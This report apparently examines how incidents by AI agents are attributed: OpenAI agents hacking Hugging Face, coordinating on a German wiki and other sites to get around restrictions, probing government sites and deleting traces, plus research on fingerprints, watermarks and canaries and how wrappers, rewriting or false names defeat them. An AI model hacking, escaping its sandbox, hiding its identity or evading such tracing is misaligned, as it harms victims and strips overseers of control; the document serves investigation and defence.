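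The storage account is better evidence of a single operation, since the two companies found it separately and from opposite ends. But tracing the account to its owner would have misled investigators, because it belonged to an unrelated user of Organization 1 whose credential had leaked onto the internet. That user was in the same position as Karen in Lin's example.

Each match therefore had an innocent explanation, but the three together are hard to explain that way. A second attacker would have had to take the same credentials, borrow the same stranger's account and route traffic through OpenAI's server, all within a few days of OpenAI's agents doing the same. OpenAI told Hugging Face its conclusion the same day and announced it on 21 July.

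Neither company could have traced the intrusion on its own. Hugging Face had records of the hostname and the account, but couldn't see the agents behind them. OpenAI had the agents' logs, but could tell from the stored credentials only that its agents had obtained some keys. It needed Hugging Face to say that an intruder had used them. The match also depended on OpenAI choosing to report the credentials. If it had quietly deleted the files, Hugging Face would have had only a hostname and a stranger's account as evidence.

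Once the companies had exchanged information, the remaining questions were unusually easy to answer. OpenAI was the developer, vendor and operator, so it did not have to match a session to a customer or ask another firm for logs. It could also tell apart the two models involved, which an outsider would have found very hard. The research model did most of the attacking, but an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model, reproduced one of the attacks against a different Hugging Face machine. According to Redwood Research, a safety organisation that examined the agents' transcripts, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched across several models.

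OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The monitoring system had recorded the signals, but OpenAI did not yet treat them as part of a larger problem.

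### What the attackers left in public

Some of the evidence that linked the two companies had been on the open internet since July. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how a small team found it. Three of its members worked at a startup called Parse and had learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found public short links containing pieces of code, which they assembled into a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another set of links referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server. The team then checked millions of links from the period of the attack and rebuilt more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads.

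These files mentioned both the victim and the source. In principle, an outsider who read them in mid-July could have connected the two companies before the companies did. But the team searched in September, when it already knew about the attack and could recognise both names. By then, a forger could also have written files mentioning Hugging Face and Artifactory.

The files are very unlikely to be forged, because Hugging Face confirmed that they matched material from its own investigation, much of which it had never published. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, which had stayed online for more than two months, but it said it already had copies of the files. The agents had also tried to delete traces of their work, evidently without much success.

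### The German wiki

The first case in which outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents from public traces alone was on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The 25-year-old site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by agents, most of them on this wiki. The agents were working on timed research questions and used the pages to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

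The researchers began looking for such activity after the Hugging Face attack. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to, and its answers included old wikis. The wiki kept most earlier edits, so the researchers could read pages that its moderator had deleted.

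The researchers had little trouble recognising the authors as agents, because the posts came faster than people could write them and the authors called themselves and each other agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names. Working out whose agents they were was harder, and the researchers relied on several kinds of evidence.

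About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names alone would have been poor evidence. A prankster or a competitor who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have chosen similar ones, and agents on the same wiki also impersonated the moderators.

The network addresses were harder to fake but less specific. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), 98.5 percent of the suspected edits on the wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

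The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the program OpenAI uses to open web pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. This pointed to OpenAI's services, but any ChatGPT user might have prompted the visits. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a page for people who run websites, even an address from the company's published lists identifies a network that OpenAI operates and not a specific user.

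The timing is stronger evidence. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. Agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited the site. According to Von Arx and colleagues, 30 percent of all the activity by people at OpenAI took place that day. They conclude that OpenAI discovered the message board and probably shut the agents down.

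Employees of an innocent company might also have visited a wiki full of accounts bearing their employer's name, but they could not have stopped the edits. However, the edits might have stopped because a moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since early June, or because the agents' task had ended.

A later study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that similar requests on an unrelated service, urlquery.net, fell sharply on the same day. The wiki's moderator had no control over that site, which makes the moderator an unlikely cause. The agents may still have stopped because a task ended, but that would also suggest that one organisation controlled the agents on both sites. A hoaxer could in theory have watched the wiki's public visitor log and stopped in response, but would already have had to write thousands of detailed posts about obscure research questions, long before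 anyone was known to be reading.

Reporters also had sources that the researchers lacked. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story of 4 September, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company's spokesperson replied that it could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not seen. OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

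OpenAI confirmed the researchers' account that it controlled the agents, but did not say when it had found out about their activity, which the visits and the sudden stop had seemed to reveal. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date. The researchers' account of how the activity ended therefore remains an inference.

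### Following the same agents to other sites

Investigators could use the wiki posts to look for the same agents elsewhere. Five days after the first report, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) reviewed the findings of six individuals and groups. Many had searched for text that also appeared on the German wiki, or for the same or similar usernames. Others looked for the same unusual research questions, such as how common cancer was in Iowa. Some also traced the activity to Azure addresses.

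Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, while Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. The sites included link shorteners run by two universities and a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008.

A long string of identical text on two sites is good evidence of a common source if the text was not already public. After 4 September, anyone could copy a name or phrase from the researchers' report and plant it somewhere else. Posts dated earlier could not have copied the report, if the site recorded the dates reliably. A shared research question is weaker evidence, because two developers may give their agents the same test.

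Urlquery is a security service that opens links on request and publishes a report of what happened. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a Transluce study, identified tens of thousands of requests to the service that apparently came from AI agents. Most of these agents were trying to look up statistics, but in three cases they turned to hacking after ordinary methods failed. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June.

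Cable and colleagues tied the second and third attempts to the German wiki's agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. Agents on the wiki had been exchanging answers about data from both organisations. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a wiki post from 21 June in which an agent asks for exact Australian prescription figures and for help retrieving them. Urlquery recorded the attempt on the Australian institute on 20 and 21 June. In both places, the agents were using outside services to get around limits on their web access.

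The New Mexico attempt also took place while the wiki was active, but Cable and colleagues did not directly link it to the wiki's agents. Timing is weak evidence when a swarm has been active for a month, since much unrelated activity will happen during that time.

Cable and colleagues grade their evidence as higher or moderate confidence. They traced complex use of urlquery by agents back to 6 March, two months before any previously reported incident. They also found bursts of requests from November 2025 for some of the same data, but these were less sophisticated, and the researchers were less sure that the same agents had made them. They say their evidence is consistent with the agents having learned these habits over one or more training runs, but does not prove it.

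On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. The case centred on a Medicare data portal, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues thought the announcement probably overlapped with the incident they had found, so it supports their attribution of the Australian attempt but does not confirm every detail.

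A week later, the same group examined requests that agents had sent through a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of how well AI systems find information online. The question asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who had reported racial harassment, and the agents had requested data for the same states, school year and type of harassment.

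The match is strong evidence that the agents were taking a test, because few people would want that exact combination of figures. It doesn't identify who was giving the test, since Google published the questions and any developer can use them. The evidence pointing to OpenAI included a tag beginning with "oai" in more than 10,000 of the requests. Anyone could have added the tag, as with the usernames on the wiki. But almost all of the tagged requests concerned the test question, so a forger would have had to copy the task as well as the tag.

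An agent or agents made a similar set of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of these contained hacking attempts. The methods and dates resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues declined to attribute the requests to OpenAI with confidence, because different agents can arrive at the same methods, especially if developers train them on similar tasks.

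### What public records could not settle

Majid and colleagues at the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating the same activity using only public data. They found that agents had reached several pre-production systems, where organisations test websites before releasing them. One belonged to the Australian institute. Some of these systems returned data, but as far as the investigators knew, all of it was already public. They also found agents probing a wider range of organisations, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic.

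Their investigation shows more about what the agents did than about whose agents they were. It started from reports that had already named OpenAI, so it did not identify the company independently. Many of the September investigations similarly relied on the German wiki. If the attribution of the wiki had been wrong, several later attributions would have been wrong too.

Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had obtained sensitive data, because some of the services the agents used had erased their records or kept them private. Similarly, Cable and colleagues saw no successful hack in urlquery's public reports, but users can also request private scans, so a successful hack could have left no public record. Monitors had a similar doubt after North Korea's 2009 test, when they detected no xenon.

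### Comparing the traces

| Trace | What it can identify | How easily someone could fake it | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | A likely connection between two investigations | Hard if the credentials are secret, easy if they have leaked | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them |
| OpenAI's hostname in Hugging Face's records | A server involved in the attack, as source or victim | Possible for someone who knows the name or has broken into the server | Yes, by OpenAI |
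| Shared account at Organization 1 | One operation seen from both ends, but not its operator | Possible for anyone with the leaked credential | Yes, by both companies |
| Scripts behind public short links | The target and the servers the attackers used | Easy to write, hard to match to unpublished evidence | Hugging Face confirmed the match |
| Names on the wiki | The developer that the agents claim | Very easily | OpenAI acknowledged the agents |
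| "oai" tags in requests | Possibly the developer | Very easily | The Department of Education commented only on the effects |
| Azure addresses | The cloud provider | Hard to forge, but anyone can rent a machine there | Consistent with OpenAI's acknowledgement |
| Visits from OpenAI-linked addresses | The company's interest in the site | Hard for an outsider | OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki |
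| Sudden stop in activity | Common control of the agents | Easy on one site, harder on several at once | OpenAI did not explain the stop |
| Identical text on several sites | A common source | Hard before publication, easy afterwards | OpenAI acknowledged "several internet sites", according to NDTV |
| Shared targets, tactics and timing | The same swarm, or agents with the same task | Moderately hard | Partly, for the Australian sites |

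The traces that pointed most directly to OpenAI were among the easiest to fake, while traces that were harder to fake usually identified something less useful, such as a cloud provider. The attributions were convincing because investigators combined both kinds of trace and, in the Hugging Face case, also because each company held details that the other had not published.

### Which cases come to light

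These successes are a poor guide to how often investigators can trace an agent. The agents were careless about their identity. Many put OpenAI's name on their accounts, and they left thousands of messages on a site that kept deleted text. They tried to hide some of their activity, for example by using Tor, a network that conceals users' addresses, but no operator was trying to conceal their connection to OpenAI. A criminal could tell an agent to use neutral names, or to put a competitor's name on its accounts.

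OpenAI also had the logs and eventually acknowledged its role. An operator who ran an open-weight model privately could have stayed silent, and the researchers' conclusion about the wiki would have remained what Ars Technica calls an educated guess. Such cases are less likely to appear in lists of confirmed attributions, however good the evidence is.

The search method added a further bias. Investigators could use the names, phrases and test questions from the German wiki to find more sites that the same agents had used, but they had no such clues for other developers' agents. The number of incidents traced to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its agents misbehave more often than other companies' agents.

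It is also unclear how many incidents went undetected. The agents' use of urlquery went unreported for about six months, even though the reports were public. Seismologists learned only from Soviet-era archives which nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk they had missed. A comparable check on agents would require developers to search their own logs for incidents that no outsider has noticed.

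## Can a model be recognised from what it writes and does?

Hugging Face could not tell from its logs of the July intrusion which model the agents were using. Researchers are trying to identify models by their fingerprints, which are distinctive patterns in their outputs or behaviour. In many laboratory tests, researchers can pick the right model from a list of candidates more than 90 percent of the time. The results are much weaker when the model is not on the list or runs under conditions the researchers have not sampled, and both are likely after a real incident.

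Identifying the model does not identify the operator. But if only one company hosts that model, investigators know which vendor to ask for logs.

### How a classifier learns a model's habits

Fingerprinting is a classification problem in which a program decides which of several known models produced a sample. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 labelled responses from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of the test texts, compared with the 20 percent expected from random guessing.

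That accuracy applies to a test in which each of the five models wrote a fifth of the texts. An investigator could not be 97.1 percent sure of a label in a real case, where some models are far more common than others and the true author may not be one of the five.

Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained new classifiers on them to find out which features mattered. Shuffling the words lowered the accuracy only to 88.9 percent, so most of the evidence is in the choice of words. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". A classifier trained on only the formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists, was still right 73.1 percent of the time.

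Researchers can also measure an agent's behaviour, such as the order of its tool calls, its response to an error or the time between clicks.

### Questioning a live model

Active methods send chosen inputs to a running model and compare its replies with those of known models. In an early example, *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) started with about 50 queries and selected eight that worked well together. They tried asking who had created the model, whether climate change was real and how to build a bomb. Refusals were useful because their wording differs between models and depends little on the operator's instructions. The researchers ran 42 model versions under many different system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and tested the classifier only on prompts it had not seen in training. It identified 95.3 percent of the models from eight replies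 and about 90 percent from three.

Even one-word replies can be enough to recognise a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked models in four languages for things like a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. Bruckner could not distinguish the answers of one company's flagship model, sold under the company's own brand, from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

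To identify the model behind an agent, researchers use tasks instead of questions. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks that showed whether they checked their edits, how they recovered from a temporary failure and what they did when a specification contradicted a test. They tested 24 models in three harnesses (the software around a model). A classifier picked the right model 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the harness.

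Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, told agents to copy awkward strings of characters exactly into a tool call. Models break text into pieces in different ways, so a string that one model copies correctly may come out damaged from another. The tool then returns an error and the agent tries to repair the call. For each candidate model M, the researchers estimated how likely it was to produce the first result E and then each repair step r:

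P(trace | M) = P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

The researchers chose the model that made the observed traces most probable, after adjusting for the traces' length. The six candidates were GPT-4o and five older open-weight models that had been told to pose as GPT-4o. This method was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 29.6 percent for a classifier based on writing style. The repairs were essential for telling apart two sizes of Llama 3. The smaller model often got stuck making the same kind of correction, while the larger one tended to fix the underlying problem.

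Active methods, which query the model directly, suit a customer who suspects that a service is running a cheaper model than it advertises. After an incident, however, the agent has usually stopped, and its operator may be unknown or may refuse access. Investigators can still query vendors' models to collect samples for comparison, but they often have only the traces the agent left behind.

### Working from traces alone

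Passive methods use only what the agent did or wrote during its own task. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all through the same harness. A script on each page recorded their clicks, scrolling and keystrokes, with times. The researchers turned each visit into 41 measurements, such as the average time between clicks, and trained classifiers on them. The best classifier had an average F1 score of 73 to 79 percent, depending on the task. F1 combines the share of a model's visits that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model. Guessing would score about 7 percent. Timing was the most useful evidence. The classifier scored only 27 percent after ten recorded events and 72 percent after a hundred, so it needed a fairly long visit.

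Lugoloobi and colleagues present this as a danger to people who use agents, since a hostile website could choose an attack that suits the model. A website owner could also use the same records to investigate an attack by an agent.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a real intrusion. The researchers built decoy servers that offered passwords and keys, and had agents attack them. To get the credentials, an agent had to state which model it was using and write documents such as a risk assessment or a note on how to undo a change. The defenders could not question the model directly and saw only what the agent sent to the server. From the writing alone, they picked the right model out of 15 candidates in 45 percent of attacks on one decoy and 54 percent on another. The model names that the agents gave were right in 88 and 90 percent of cases, and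 using both the names and the writing raised accuracy to just over 90 percent on both decoys.

These figures show what a defender can learn by preparing a decoy. An ordinary victim such as Hugging Face would have a record of commands and requests but much less prose to analyse. Pasquini and colleagues describe another study, Trace, whose classifier identified the right model family in 98 percent of sessions from shell commands alone. However, the classifier had to choose between only seven models, one from each family, and was trained and tested on a single attack scenario.

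Traces can also identify the harness. Some harnesses hide passwords before they reach the model, and each handles slow commands differently. Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy that left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and offered several kinds of credential to see which ones the agent could use. The decoy identified the right harness, out of four, in 92 percent of attacks. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use network and browser traces to recognise which product a web-browsing agent is. If that product runs only on its developer's own models, as ChatGPT's agent does, this would also point to a vendor.

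Investigators sometimes find better evidence than a fingerprint, such as the attacker's own files. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files, which let the security company Palo Alto Networks identify the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent).

### When a model gives the wrong name

Models often misidentify themselves, even when nobody has told them to lie. In the LLMmap tests, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3. Only one of the models tested gave its exact version. Misidentification usually happens because developers train one model on another's output.

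The agents that attacked the decoys stated a model name 16,925 times, and 7,854 of these names were wrong. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried 69 different strings and gave its true name once. Most of the wrong names were placeholders, company names or retired models such as GPT-4o, and very few belonged to another of the 15 candidate models. Pasquini and colleagues therefore discarded the common false names and accepted the first plausible name that remained, which was correct in 89 percent of attacks.

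This rule fails if the operator tells the agent to lie about its name. In a test with six models, the agents gave the false name they had been told to use 92 percent of the time, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95 to 8 percent. The accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent. The initial 81 percent was higher than in the main test, but this test was smaller and used only one task, which the classifier had already seen these models do.

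As a defence, Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a stated name only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise judging by the writing. This raised overall accuracy from 8 to 79 percent. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models without samples. An operator who wanted to frame another company could give the name of a model that has samples, and the rule would accept it. The account names on the German wiki were weak evidence for the same reason.

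### Disguise, new settings and retraining

Rewriting a text does not necessarily remove its fingerprint. When Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the responses, their classifiers still identified the source model with 91.4 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 91.8 percent after translation into Chinese, but fell to 58.1 percent after summarising. However, the researchers trained new classifiers on each kind of rewritten text. An investigator who did not know that a text had been rewritten, or how, would have no such samples to train on.

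In a test with four models, Lugoloobi and colleagues told the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure, and the F1 score of a classifier trained on normal browsing fell from 92 to 44 percent. Retraining the classifier on agents following the procedure raised its score to 96 percent. Random delays between actions had a similar effect, and retraining again recovered most of the loss. A simple disguise may therefore work only until investigators have collected examples of it.

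Changing the harness can also hide a model's identity. In a comparison of six models, a classifier trained on one harness did about as well as guessing when tested on another. Training on both brought the score back to between 74 and 81 percent. Classifiers also transferred poorly between Wikipedia and Amazon. Writing seems more stable than clicks and timing, since the decoy classifiers that used only writing lost at most four percentage points on an unfamiliar harness and nine on an unfamiliar task.

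Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) is harder to deal with because it changes the model itself. *SetPrint* (2026) notes that people routinely fine-tune and redistribute models, which makes their origin difficult to establish. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B, which it often confused with fine-tuned versions of the same model.

Training on another model's outputs can also make unrelated models look alike. Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could tell the two apart 96.5 percent of the time before this training and 59.8 percent afterwards, where guessing would give 50. When they trained one copy of a Qwen model on text from Llama and another on text from Gemma, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. An investigator might therefore recognise the model that supplied the training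 text and wrongly conclude that it had carried out the attack.

### Models that are not on the list

Most of the high accuracies come from tests with a closed list of candidates, where the right answer is always on the list. These tests are easier because the classifier only has to pick the closest match, even if it is a poor one. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list, their classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's texts to ChatGPT.

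Identifying a model is also easier when there are fewer candidates. On one of their tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an F1 score of 97 percent with two candidates, but 78 percent with 14. Real investigators may have to consider hundreds of models, including privately fine-tuned ones.

A classifier can instead include an "unknown" category. When Wang and colleagues included unlisted models from the same families as the listed ones, their classifier's balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was only about 80 percent. LLMmap correctly identified whether a model was new about 82 percent of the time. Browsing behaviour worked less well, and the model easiest to recognise when listed was among the hardest to flag as unknown when unlisted.

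If investigators can get samples of a new model, they can add it to the list. LLMmap was 81.2 percent accurate on models that its classifier had not trained on, once the researchers had added a reference sample of each. The main model in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have obtained a sample. A classifier might have matched it to a released OpenAI model, which would have pointed to the right company, or it might have matched it to a competitor's model. Hugging Face would have had no good way to tell which had happened.

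### Marks added on purpose

*AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which someone adds deliberately. A common kind of text watermark uses a secret key to favour some words over others as the model writes. If the key favours half the vocabulary at each step, a 400-word text without the watermark would contain about 200 favoured words, with a standard deviation of 10. If a detector with the key counts 260, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google has reportedly used a text watermark, SynthID-Text, in Gemini.

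A watermark of this kind can survive light editing because many of the favoured words remain. Wang and colleagues report that newer designs recover a mark from edited text better, but that small changes to individual characters can still defeat detection. Text watermarks are also poorly suited to agents. *AgentMark* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about bookmarking and tagging a post, which the software may reduce to the actions "bookmarking" and "tagging", losing the words that carried the watermark. Zhao and colleagues add that changing word choices inside a tool call can break the exact syntax the tool requires.

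Behavioural watermarks put the mark in the agent's choice of actions. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several designs. Agent Guide makes an agent slightly more likely to choose certain actions. AgentMark hides an identifier in the agent's choices without changing how likely each action is, and AgentWM chooses between sequences of tool calls that do the same job.

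These marks can survive the loss of the original text, but they have other weaknesses. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, report that in AgentMark's own tests, rewording the information the agent received reduced recovery of the identifier's bits to 16.8 percent. Renaming a tool was enough to disrupt decoding in all three earlier designs they considered. They propose marking groups of actions with similar meanings, so that exact names matter less. They also found that earlier researchers had studied how to remove such marks but had not tested whether someone could forge them.

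A developer can also mark a model by training its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives an unusual reply to a secret question. The developer can later put that question to a service suspected of running a copy. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the mark, so the test doesn't depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the copy. But further training may weaken the mark, and an operator can filter the replies. The test also requires questioning the model, so it would not help a victim who has only a log of what the agent did.

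Watermarks are of limited use against an uncooperative operator, because someone running an open-weight model can usually turn off a watermark that the software adds during generation. A vendor can keep its watermark on, but the mark adds little to the usage logs the vendor already has. It could still help if a victim had a piece of text but did not know which vendor to ask, because each vendor could check the text for its own mark before searching its logs.

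### Signatures that change

Nuclear signatures are more stable than model fingerprints because they depend on physics. Cerium-141 decays at the same rate now as in 1949, so chemists can apply the same measurement to a new bomb. Each new version of a model can write and behave differently, and no theory predicts how, so researchers have to collect new samples and test their classifiers again.

The harness affects a model's fingerprint much as local rock affects seismic waves, and investigators have to calibrate for both. The rock under a test site stays much the same for decades, but an operator can switch harnesses in minutes.

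Nuclear analysts also lack some reference samples, but samples from AI models can become unavailable even if they were once easy to get. Investigators tracing an attack a year later need samples from the version that was in use at the time. Once the vendor has retired that version, outsiders can no longer query it and must rely on samples someone has kept.

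## How can an observed action be linked to an account?

Once investigators know which vendor to ask, the vendor still has to find one session among millions. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor search for a canary planted where the agent would read it. Under other proposals, agents would identify themselves in advance. Occasionally a vendor notices the abuse in its own logs, as Anthropic did in 2025 when a group used its coding agent for espionage.

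### The canary protocol

The protocol involves the operator, the agent, the victim, the vendor and a fifth party, which Chocron and colleagues call the authority. The authority places the canaries and sends the request to the vendor. It could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure company. The vendor must verify the authority's identity and keep a record of its requests.

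Suppose the bicycle shop's agent is still looking up prices page by page, and the wholesaler wants to know whose agent it is. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The authority lists *n* canaries that would fit naturally into the wholesaler's pages. It picks *k* of them at random, keeps the choice secret and adds them to a page the agent is about to read.
2. It records the time τ when the agent reads the page. It then sends each vendor the *k* canaries, a threshold *m* and a time window from τ − δ to τ + δ. The margin δ allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
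3. Each vendor checks the inputs of every session that was active in the window and counts how many of the *k* canaries appear. A session matches if it contains at least *m* of them.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the candidates to the authority for investigation or legal process.

The search takes place inside the vendor's systems, so the authority sees nothing from unrelated sessions. The vendor has to search only the sessions that were active in the window, so the amount of work depends on how many there were. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor is honest and keeps the request secret from the operator.

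Placing the canary can be harder than searching for it. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can contact it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict the next one, which may be possible if, for example, the agent is working through a company's staff list in order. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.

### Exact strings and general traits

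A lexical canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. The vendor can find it with an ordinary text search. This usually works if the operator is merely careless, although the agent's software may lose the string by summarising a page or mistranscribing a phone call.

A malicious operator can install a wrapper, a program that rewrites incoming content before it reaches the vendor. This can destroy a canary that is an exact string, even if the operator doesn't know which strings are canaries. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are traits such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. These can survive paraphrasing, and the vendor finds them with a trained classifier.

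A single trait, such as an angry caller, appears in many sessions, so the authority identifies a session by a secret combination of traits. Chocron and colleagues choose traits that are about equally common in ordinary content, so that none stands out. The traits also carry information the agent needs, so an operator who removes them should make the agent worse at its task.

### How often a search finds the wrong session

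Some unrelated calls will match by chance. If a vendor searches N unrelated calls and each has probability p of matching, the expected number of false matches is N × p.

The last six characters of RMA-7T4Q19 come from 36 symbols (26 letters and ten digits), which allow 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, different codes. If each of one million unrelated calls contained one code of this form, the vendor could expect about 0.0005 chance matches per search, or one in roughly 2,000 such searches.

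Traits are much less distinctive. Five traits with ten possible values each give only 100,000 combinations, so the same search would produce about ten chance matches even if the vendor required all five traits to match.

Both calculations assume that every value is equally likely and that the values in unrelated calls are independent of the canary. The authority can ensure this for a code by generating it at random. The second calculation also assumes that the five traits are independent of one another, which is often false. For example, angry callers may tend to use short sentences and demand refunds, which would make that combination more common than calculated.

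In the hacking experiment by Chocron and colleagues, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 out of 28 traits in ordinary sessions, or about 22 percent. If the traits were independent, about 1 percent of these sessions would contain at least four of five secret traits by chance. But the measured rate was 3.6 percent, although this is a rough estimate from only 150 sessions.

### Results in three settings

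Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in three settings. For communication agents, they generated 200,000 conversations and used 30 writing habits as semantic canaries. For web agents, they added canaries to 10,000 real web pages and compared these with about 200,000 unmarked pages, using 28 traits such as whether a page looked like a government site or a hobby site. For hacking, they had an agent attack 15 practice websites and planted canaries in the sites' responses.

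Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody interfered with them. The researchers recovered every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier in the practice websites' responses. On ordinary web pages, recovery depended on where they had put the canary, because software that extracts a page's content often discards hidden fields but usually keeps visible text.

In the hacking test, the researchers also tried wrappers that searched for and removed identifiers. The agent's success rate fell from 46 to 27 percent with a wrapper that removed tracking data in general, and to 9 percent with one that looked for canaries. File names survived well because the agent needed working links. Chocron and colleagues still don't consider lexical canaries safe against a malicious operator, who could reword a page without breaking it.

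The semantic canary tests compared two kinds of rewriting. A general wrapper paraphrased everything, while a targeted one had the full list of possible traits and replaced each one it found with another. The authority planted five traits each time.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Found without rewriting | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages that matched |
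|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting was less effective on web pages than on short messages, because web pages repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text, while a short message may express a trait only once. But in a separate test with nine traits, rewriting messages more than doubled their length and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers. The effect on the hacking agent's performance is less certain, because planting the traits alone lowered its success rate from 46 to 21 percent in one small test and raised it to 50 percent in another.

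Keeping the choice of traits secret gives only limited protection. If the operator removes a fixed set of *s* traits from everything the agent reads, Chocron and colleagues calculate the chance of escaping a match as

P(escape) = Σ C(s, j) × C(n − s, k − j) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum runs from j = k − m + 1 to k. With 28 possible traits, five planted and four needed for a match, an operator who successfully removes ten traits escapes about 60 percent of the time. If the authority plants seven traits and still requires four, the operator escapes only about 18 percent of the time, but more innocent sessions will match.

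An operator could also discard every page or message that contains at least *m* of the possible traits. This always prevents a match if the operator's classifier works as well as the vendor's, but ordinary content contains the same traits, so at strict settings the operator would have to discard 84 percent of ordinary conversations or 46 percent of ordinary web pages.

The bigger problem is false matches, because unrelated sessions far outnumber the right one. At the 1.5 percent false-match rate for conversations, one million unrelated sessions would produce 15,000 false matches. Chocron and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.2 percent by planting nine traits and requiring six of them for a match. That would still produce 2,000 false matches, and the search then found only 79 percent of marked conversations.

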